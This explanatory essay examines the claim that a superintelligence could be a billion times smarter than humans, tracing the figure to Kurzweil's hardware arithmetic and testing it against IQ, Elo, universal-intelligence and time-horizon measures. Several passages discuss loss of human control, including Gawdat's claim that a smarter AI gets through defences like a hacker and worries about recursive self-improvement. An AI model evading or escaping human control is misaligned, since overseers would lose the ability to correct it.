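# Takeoff speed and the claim that a superintelligence could be a billion times smarter than humans

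## Who says a superintelligence could be a billion times smarter than humans?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers usually place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long it takes. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

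It is an open question how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could be. Since 2005, several futurists and executives have answered with a multiple, the best known being a billion. The popular version of the claim is that AI will be a billion times smarter than humans by the middle of the century, perhaps soon after it matches them, and that people will then be unable to control it. The number comes from a calculation about computer hardware by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist.

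### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of what he called the Singularity, a profound and disruptive change in what humans can do. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by the research group AI Impacts, matches the book's numbers.

Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to imitate one human brain. With the world's population rounded up to 10¹⁰, that makes about 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together. He expected $1,000 to buy the same amount of computing by the mid-2040s. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation when he wrote, and he expected that to reach $1 trillion (10¹² dollars) by 2030. A trillion dollars is 10⁹ times $1,000, so one year's spending would buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the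 total for all human brains.

The division is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Kurzweil also gave a more conservative estimate for the brain, 10¹⁹ calculations a second, for a simulation that reproduces the finer behaviour inside each nerve cell. With that figure, humanity's total rises to 10²⁹ and the ratio falls from a billion to a million. The price forecast matters more. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, so his figure for the mid-2040s requires a billion-fold improvement in at most fifteen years, or a doubling every six months. Elsewhere in the book he put the doubling time at one year, which over fifteen years yields a factor of only about 33,000. The forecast works only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says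 that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the past six decades. At that pace a billion-fold improvement takes 51 years.

Kurzweil's ratio compares the capacity of all the computers the world buys in a year with that of all human brains, not one machine with one person. Against a single brain, the same 10³⁵ gives a ratio of 10¹⁹. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil set a year's production of hardware against a standing stock of brains, though the mismatch probably makes little difference if hardware lasts only a few years. A more serious objection on the same page is that there is no clear reason to single out a billion. By Kurzweil's own numbers, a year's new machines match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that would not already transform the world.

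Most importantly, both halves measure computation. Calculations per second are an input to thinking and don't determine which problems a machine can solve or how well. Kurzweil acknowledged this in the same book, writing that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software matters even more. Genewein and colleagues do a similar calculation from current trends but distinguish compute from capability. Better chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective compute (the amount of computation times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) by about ten each year, so another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They think it is impossible to say definitively whether capability would then grow in proportion or only rise slowly, by equal steps.

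Kurzweil has restated the multiple several times, applying it to different things. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that computers would become a billion times more powerful within 25 years. In a line quoted in AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, he said that humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billion-fold by 2045 by merging with their machines. The publisher's text for his *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) gives a millionfold increase by the same date. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the whole universe could support intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, so he did not intend a billion as a ceiling.

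### How "more powerful" became "smarter"

The version most people encounter comes from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for speculative projects. In *Scary Smart* (2021), he expects AI to be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049, and he compares the gap to that between a fly and Einstein. Walker & Dunlop, a property-finance firm that held a public conversation with him, gives the year as 2045 in its summary.

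Kurzweil compared the calculations per second of the world's yearly output of computers with those of all human brains together, while Gawdat compares the intelligence of AI with that of humans. Gawdat probably took the number from Kurzweil, though this is hard to prove. Another of Gawdat's lines also comes from Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as predicting that the twenty-first century will hold more like 20,000 years of progress than 100, and in January 2022 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* printed nearly the same sentence under Gawdat's name.

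Gawdat does not claim to have a measure of intelligence. In an interview with Thought Economics he said, "We don't really know what intelligence is." Later in the same interview he put people at 1% of the machines' intelligence, which would make the machines a hundred times as intelligent as people. He also spoke of the power of AI doubling every year. Thirty doublings make a billion, and his book came out 28 years before 2049, so steady yearly doubling would produce a number of about the right size. But that would be a doubling of "power", and getting from power to intelligence requires a further argument. Gawdat's billion is best read as a way of saying "unimaginably more".

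Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, replied to the *La Presse* article. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that serious researchers cannot make such predictions unless they regard them as part of a science-fiction film, because research does not advance at a steady rate. A field can be stuck on one problem for decades, as physics has been on unifying its forces, or advance quickly after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. Readers should be warier of forecasts like this when they look more exact. Bengio added that Gawdat had been an office manager at Google, which understates Gawdat's role and has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

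In the same reply, Bengio argued that the brain is a machine and proves that its level of intelligence is possible, so nothing should prevent people from building AI at least as smart as they are. He was confident that AI could go further, since it would have more data and memory and need not inherit human biases. He doubted the word "wildly", because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow and nobody has yet found where the limits of intelligence lie. His objection therefore applies to the date, the multiple and anyone's certainty about a vast gap, but not to the possibility of smarter-than-human AI.

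### Ten thousand, or one thousand

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that a future superintelligence would be 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person alive, according to Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*. Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, reported that Son expected it within a decade and put AGI at only ten times human intelligence. Most researchers set the bar for AGI far lower than that. In June 2025 Son was still speaking of superintelligence within ten years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider* (2025).

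On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang was reacting to news from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. A week earlier Alpöge had said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams reported Wang's post.

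Kurzweil's figure of a billion is a million times larger than Wang's figure of a thousand. If the figures were estimates of one quantity, a gap that wide would need explaining, and somebody would have tried to narrow it. Nobody has, because Kurzweil's is the only figure quoted here that comes with a calculation, and his calculation is about hardware. Whether intelligence can be multiplied at all is a separate problem. The alarm does not depend on the billion, since Wang reached much the same worry as Gawdat with a number a million times smaller.

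### What counts as superintelligence

The term "superintelligence" is hardly better defined than the multiples. On the day of Wang's post, Elon Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns*. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, saw no risk of it arriving. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent.

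The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the wording that AI Myths quotes, superintelligences are intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains of thought. This excludes a pocket calculator, which outperforms people only at arithmetic. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could reach this level by running faster, by combining many lesser minds, or by being better in quality. But he compares it with the best individual humans, as does a petition to halt the development of superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives the petition's definition as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

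Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. While their AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, their superintelligence must beat large organisations of experts on virtually everything. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence must reliably outdo them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because with today's tools they might build a superintelligence first and hand the problem to it.

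A definition like this is far more useful than a multiple because it describes something that one could in principle observe. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds, would be an extraordinary result, but Genewein and colleagues rule out success in one field as sufficient. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 years of labour, so a system that did the same work in one year would pass this demanding test by replacing 200,000 experts. A billion is 5,000 times larger than that. The figure is a head count rather than a measure of intelligence, and the test sets a minimum, so it doesn't rule out larger gaps. Still, an AI could be a superintelligence in a very strong sense without being anywhere near a billion times smarter than humans.

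### Good's argument for an explosion

These definitions leave out how an AI would get from the human level to the higher one, and how fast. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic answer in 1965, in a passage that AI Myths reprints. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

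The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute. If machine design is intellectual work, a machine that is better at all intellectual work is better at design. The argument is weaker after that, because the fact that each machine can design a better one doesn't determine how much better the next will be or how long it will take to build. A series of improvements that shrink each time can continue forever without an explosion. Good also started with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so his passage doesn't cover the stretch from AGI to that point, which is where a takeoff starts.

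François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, made a different objection in the essay that AI Myths quotes. He argued that the ability to solve problems, including designing AI, resides mostly in shared tools and accumulated knowledge rather than in individual brains. As evidence he pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionally exceptional things. The comparison with AI is limited because a brilliant person is still one person, whereas software can run in many copies that pool what they learn. Genewein and colleagues expect that advantage to widen as computing grows. Chollet also argued that people have long used better tools to make better tools, and that friction has grown along with progress. This point holds even if copies of software can pool what they learn. Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI's contribution to it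 grows faster than the difficulty of further advances, and Good did not consider that growing difficulty.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who repeat that AI will be a billion times smarter and therefore uncontrollable are claiming that a huge capability gap (a difference between what an AI and humans can achieve) is possible, that it would open fast, and that humans would then lose control. Few people in this history hold all three claims on the same grounds. In his reply, Bengio accepts a gap but doubts that it would be huge. Good argued that it would open fast but didn't estimate its size. Kurzweil accepted the billionfold figure, but he put sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he expected civilisation to still be human afterwards.

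Gawdat does hold all three, but his argument for the last doesn't rely on the others. "We cannot control them because they are smarter," he told Thought Economics, adding that the smartest hacker in the room always gets through the defences. Whether or not that argument is sound, the billion figure doesn't strengthen it, because the same argument would apply to an AI only twice as smart as its makers. Wang treated speed and size separately. He found it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and "equally hard" to imagine them controlling a system a thousand times more capable. The two dangers call for different evidence. A vast gap that took fifty years to open would leave time for laws, tests and reconsideration, while a modest one that opened in a month might not.

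## Can one mind be a billion times smarter than another?

Saying that one thing is so many times another requires a ratio scale, one of the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946 by what people can do with their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runners who finish first and third may be a second or an hour apart, so their places don't show that the winner was three times as fast. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. For example, 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. A ratio scale has a true zero, at which none of the quantity is left, so multiples stay the same when the units change. A ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram sack in pounds too.

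Saying that one mind is a billion times smarter than another requires a ratio scale, one with a true zero. Computing speed has such a scale, since zero calculations per second means no computing, so Kurzweil could divide the computing power of the world's computers by that of the world's brains. Researchers have several candidate measures of intelligence but no agreed ratio scale, and "a billion times smarter" would mean something different on each measure.

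### IQ is a rank

IQ is probably the measure most people have in mind, and it is the least suited to multiplication. Test publishers give their questions to a large sample of people, rank the people by their results and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean and higher than about 98% of people's scores. The score is a position in a population, so the size of the population limits how high it can go. The highest scorer among 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195. Most tests stop near 160, because too few people do better for anyone to rank them reliably.

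In *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, Mo Gawdat put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and Einstein's at 160. He said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5 and that another step of that size would mean "an IQ of 1600". That is 100 standard deviations above the mean, a score that nobody has and no test could record. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in 10²¹⁷⁴ would reach it, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

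Multiplying IQ scores is a mistake because the result depends on where the scale puts its zero. If publishers had set the mean at 0 and counted in standard deviations, the average person would score 0, and a billion times that would still be 0. Einstein's supposed 160 would be a 4, and ten times that would be 40, which converts back to an IQ of 700. "Ten times Einstein" is therefore 1,600 under one convention and 700 under the other, and neither convention is more correct.

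Gawdat's IQ figure of 155 probably comes from Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, in which ChatGPT took five verbal subtests of a standard adult test. It scored higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 people in the American norm sample. A sample of that size contains, on average, less than one person at 155, so the ranking can barely support even this score. The Diary Of CEO promises a "400-point IQ boost" from AI in its blurb for *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), a later episode with Gawdat. That would raise an average person's IQ to 500, nearly 27 standard deviations above the mean.

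An older definition of IQ was a ratio, mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. But the definition only works for children, and even for them it can't describe very high scores, since a ten-year-old with an IQ of 1,600 would have to perform like the average 160-year-old.

### Odds at the chessboard

Chess comes much closer to a ratio scale. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so "a billion times stronger" has a definite meaning in chess. It is a gap of 3,600 points, because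 a billion is nine factors of ten and each factor adds 400 points.

An opponent a billion times as strong as a chess club player rated 1,500 would have a rating of 5,100. A world champion is usually rated near 2,800, and an opponent a billion times as strong as the champion would need a rating of 6,400. The starting point matters a great deal because the champion is already about 1,800 times as strong as the club player. The player rated 5,100 is therefore only about 560,000 times as strong as the champion.

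A billion is also less extreme on this scale than it sounds. A line of ten players spans it if each beats the next at odds of 10 to 1, and many chess clubs have two members whose skill differs by enough to give those 10-to-1 odds.

Elo counts a draw as half a point and predicts average points rather than wins. To be a billion times as strong as the champion, a machine would have to win every game except about one draw in 500 million. Most experts believe that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, so the champion would only need an occasional draw, even by luck, to keep the gap much smaller. If the champion drew one game in a hundred against the best possible opponent and lost the rest, no player could be more than about 920 points stronger, which is a ratio of 199 to 1 rather than a billion to 1.

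The multiple also depends on how the contest is set up. A player who wins single games at 10 to 1 wins best-of-three matches at about 42 to 1, ignoring draws, though neither player has changed. In a game where a coin toss decides one round in ten, even perfect play gives odds of only 19 to 1. A strength ratio therefore describes two players in one game under one set of rules, and there is no obvious way to convert it into how many times smarter one mind is than another.

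### Averaging over every task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to escape the dependence on any single game by counting all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they reduce every problem to an agent and an environment. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A game, a puzzle or an exam can all take this form. The intelligence of an agent π is then:

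Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple tasks count for more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex task among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

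The score has a natural zero, for an agent that never earns any reward. It can't exceed 1, because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from each environment at 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward, has the highest possible score. If humans score h, no agent can score more than 1/h times as much, so an agent could score a billion times as much as humans only if h were at most one billionth.

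That would be a remarkably low score. A person who earned the full reward in one environment with a 29-bit description would already score nearly two billionths, so no agent could score more than about 540 million times as high. Twenty-nine bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another choice of weights as natural, and with those weights an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. No agent could then be more than twice as intelligent as the random one, and the possible multiple over humans, who presumably beat random behaviour, would be smaller still. Setting zero at the random agent's score would allow larger multiples, but they would result from that choice, just as ratios of Celsius temperatures depend on where zero is set.

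The low ceiling is due more to the formula than to the limits of machines. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A machine that far outdid people at very complex work would score hardly any higher for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify these weights.

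Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, write that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, so theorists often ignore the choice. But each bit doubles or halves the weight an environment gets in the score, so a difference of thirty bits changes that weight by a factor of about a billion.

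Changing the weights can also change the ranking. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed weights that favour an environment where any departure from one fixed pattern of behaviour brings zero reward for ever. With weights of this kind, they could bring AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum, and the score of any computable pattern of behaviour, however foolish, close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" without some natural choice of machine, which nobody has found. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, now use the score only to illustrate intelligence as a continuum with a theoretical maximum, and say they do not mean it literally.

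### Learning from less

Ord summarizes the view of François Chollet, the critic of Good's argument, as defining intelligence as capability per unit of input. Chollet therefore thinks that measuring performance misses what intelligence is. *chollet general intelligence test*, a set of notes on his proposal, explains the ratio as how far a task goes beyond what the system has met before, divided by the system's built-in knowledge and training experience. By this measure, if two systems do a task equally well, the one that started with less knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

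This kind of efficiency can be expressed as a ratio. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat human players at first, but within days they had practised enough to beat it. Professionals spend a few years learning the game. If we assume five years, the system needed about 9,000 times as much experience as they did. The result is old, but it shows that these ratios can be large.

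It also shows that the ratios have an upper limit. A learner a billion times as efficient as the professional would have to master Dota 2 from a sixth of a second of play, which doesn't contain enough information for any observer, however clever, to work out how the game works. A machine might already know the game, but that knowledge wouldn't raise its score on Chollet's measure.

Chollet thinks people are already fairly near the limit of intelligence. In one post, he mocks the idea of a future AI with "10,000 IQ", calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. The blogger Alex Towell quotes and disputes this post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell also rejects the idea of a 10,000 IQ, but he doesn't think people are near the limit. He argues that people can consider only about seven things at once, so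 they can't solve problems in which thousands of parts interact, even with notebooks and supercomputers. His main example is predicting the shapes of proteins, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system does.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a machine can far surpass people at an important task. It is weaker evidence against Chollet, because it learned from more than a hundred thousand known protein structures, which is not especially efficient learning. Even if learning efficiency has a cap, machines could still far surpass people in speed, memory or the number of things they can consider together. Chollet treats these advantages as separate from intelligence, but anyone competing with the machine would still face them.

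### What the progress charts measure

People who track AI progress mostly use more practical measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI. It then estimates the AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

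Hours form a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice another. But a doubled horizon means that the tasks are twice as long, and the method provides no way to convert that into a doubling of intelligence. A horizon of a billion hours would require tasks that take a person 500,000 working years, which nobody could time. METR's tasks currently run to about 16 hours, and METR says that its suite cannot support estimates beyond that.

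Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures in engineering. Suppose a system fails on one task in 10, later on one in 100, then on one in 1,000, and finally on none. Its average run between failures rises from 10 tasks to 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity, while its accuracy rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% to 100%. The infinity only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task.

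Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kind of computer work in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long the task. That would be enormously valuable, but the AI would not be infinitely intelligent. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job or come up with original ideas, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computing.

Ord warns that a curve of AI capability can have what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity produced by the choice of coordinates. When Karl Schwarzschild published his description of a black hole in 1916, his equations went to infinity at the hole's boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates caused the infinity. If a chart shows AI shooting up to infinity on some date, it is worth checking how the same progress looks on another measure.

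Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score for each model. The statistics resemble Elo with benchmarks as the opponents: each model gets an ability, each benchmark gets a difficulty, and the gap between them predicts what share of the problems the model will solve. This lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since only the gaps affect the predictions, Epoch had to choose the zero and the size of a point. The index is therefore at best an interval scale. A ten-point difference should mean roughly the same anywhere on it, but a model with 150 points is not 1.2 times as capable as one with 125.

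### A straight line and an explosion

Ord thinks researchers have largely overlooked a problem with all of these measures. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't determine what number to give each system, and the choice of numbers can make the same progress look very different.

Chess is again the clearest case. The progress of chess programs has been roughly linear in Elo points, but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Papers sometimes contrast this linear progress with exponential progress in other kinds of AI, but the contrast depends on measuring chess in Elo points. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that started at 1,500 and gained 400 points every ten years would reach 5,100 after ninety years, and its odds would be a billion times higher. A sceptic could describe the same results as linear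 progress, and an enthusiast as a billionfold increase in strength.

If a measure A grows in proportion to its own size, so that dA/dt = kA, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm B grows linearly, at the constant rate dB/dt = k. Taking the logarithm also turns double exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Anyone who says that AI is improving exponentially therefore has to say which scale they are using and why it is the right one.

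Some claims depend less on the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two cannot create or remove that kind of explosion. The explosion can disappear, though, on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers.

Kurzweil, the source of the billion-times figure, seems to think of intelligence logarithmically. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, once asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. According to *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on Kelly's website, The Technium, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. "So we can expect to add levels linearly," he wrote. If each level required ten times more computing than the last, a billion times more computing would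 add nine levels. Kurzweil didn't specify a factor, but his account implies that a billionfold increase in hardware would not make an AI a billion times more intelligent.

### Better at everything, with no common scale

Kelly himself goes further, arguing in the same essay that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless even without "a billion times" in front of it. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. Nobody can, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly sees minds as mixtures of many abilities, and AI as a source of new mixtures rather than a higher level on a single scale.

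He is right that a single number hides a choice of weights, but some comparisons don't need weights. In the decathlon, a scoring table converts times and distances into points. When two athletes each win some of the events, the overall result can depend on the table, but an athlete who wins all ten events wins under any sensible table. Similarly, an AI that beat people at every task would be more capable than they are, even if nobody could put the tasks on a common scale. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence works this way, and it covers only tasks that matter to people.

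The restriction to tasks that matter is necessary because, for any way of behaving, someone can invent an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in at least one. An AI can therefore dominate people only on a narrower set of tasks, such as the work people do and the contests they might have with it, and these are the tasks relevant to human control.

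Kelly's second argument is a prediction that no single entity will ever do everything better than people, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general-purpose device loses to specialised ones. He notes that machines as a class surpass human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, while no one machine beats an average person at everything physical. The trade-off is real for two designs with the same resources. It is much weaker when one has far more, since enough resources can give it an advantage at every task at once. A general AI can also hand a chess position to a chess engine, so it need not be the best at chess itself.

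Whether any AI will dominate in this way is therefore an empirical question that the idea of many dimensions doesn't settle. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they expect progress to remain jagged, with some abilities well ahead of others. As long as it does, whether an AI is smarter than a person depends on which tasks we count and how much each one matters.

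## Which machine advantages could grow a billion-fold?

Intelligence has no agreed ratio scale, but many of the inputs to thinking do, including speed, memory, bandwidth, the number of copies and total computation. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more or faster computing: input and output speed, internal processing speed, memory, the freedom to move to another computer, exact copying, and direct sharing of what one copy has learned. All except the freedom to move can be readily expressed as multiples, and some of these can grow much further than others.

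Which advantages matter depends on which of Bostrom's three forms a superintelligence takes: speed, collective or quality. *Scientific American* gives the example of a speed superintelligence that invents general relativity within an hour. A collective superintelligence improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor. "A billion times smarter" can therefore only describe speed or collective superintelligence.

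### Fast switches and slower thoughts

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's best-known comparison, between neurons and processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Bostrom adds that the brain can't do much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it has to do most of its work in parallel.

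Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains that a processor cycle is far too short for a useful piece of work, so it is wrong to conclude from clock speeds that an AI thinks ten million times as fast as a person. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of current AI, takes more than 6,000. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs perhaps 200 of these multiplications in sequence. Each token therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, which gives a speed of about 50 tokens a second.

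A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second by Erdil's conversion, while a person who types quickly writes perhaps one. The gap in writing speed is therefore about twenty-fold, compared with ten-million-fold for switching speed. But Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, has advertised more than 2,000 tokens a second for some models, or about 800 words by the same conversion.

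The gap in reading is larger. Adults read about four words a second, so a 90,000-word book takes them more than six hours. Genewein and colleagues say that current models can read several books in seconds. At one book every two seconds, a model reads about 11,000 times as fast as a person. It can process the words of a finished text in parallel, but when it writes, each word depends on the ones before it.

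The ratio of machine to human performance depends heavily on the task. Erdil notes that computers beat people by a factor of ten billion or more at multiplying 32-bit numbers. Computers have had a billion-fold advantage in this one mental skill for decades without being superintelligent.

None of this shows that today's speeds are a natural limit. An AI chip engineer replied to Erdil that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a network could run a brain-like AI about a million times as fast as a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, such hardware would need as much silicon as 310,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Erdil objected that a single chip with enough circuits for a brain would be more than a kilometre across, so signals would take too long to cross it. The engineer answered that designers would spread the network over many smaller chips, but agreed that slower machines that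 share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". But a billion-fold speedup is much harder to achieve than a million-fold one. Sandberg (2018) explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that very fast computers have to be very small because their parts must exchange signals within a cycle. Suppose that a second of human thought takes a hundred steps in sequence. A mind a million times as fast would have ten nanoseconds for each step. Light travels three metres in that time, so the machine could fill a small room. A mind a billion times as fast would have ten picoseconds, in which light travels three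 millimetres, so everything involved in one step of thought would have to fit into a space the size of a peppercorn.

### Bandwidth and memory

The speed of light also limits how fast signals can travel between the parts of a mind. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second and light travels at 300 million, so a machine can gain at most a factor of 2.5 million, far short of a billion. Optical fibres already reach about 70% of the speed of light, Sandberg notes, so this advantage has little room left to grow.

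Bandwidth, the amount of information transmitted each second, has no such cap. Human speech carries roughly 40 bits a second and the fastest links between AI chips carry several trillion, so machines are already more than a billion times ahead. But the bits are not equivalent, because a sentence relies on what the speaker and listener already know, while the links between chips mostly carry the intermediate numbers of a calculation. The machine's lead disappears if we compare those links with the traffic inside a brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimated that the brain's internal communication was one to ten times that of the supercomputers of the time.

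Whether memory could grow a billion-fold depends on how much a brain holds. Bostrom cites an estimate of about a billion bits for an adult, or 125 megabytes. A billion times that is 125 petabytes, which a large data centre can store. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) starts from the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, and arrives at 10¹⁵ bytes, eight million times as much. A billion times that is several times all the data the world produces in a year, so a machine could hardly find enough worth remembering to fill it.

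### Copies

A trained AI is a file, so making another copy takes only the hardware to run it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stops it. The copies could also learn together, whereas people have to teach each newcomer from the beginning. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases regularly, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

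A billion copies of a mind can't speed up every job as much as one mind that runs a billion times as fast. The reading guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, even a billion workers cannot finish it more than a hundred times as fast as one. Copies help most with jobs that divide into independent parts, such as testing a million candidate drugs in simulation.

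### Ten times a year

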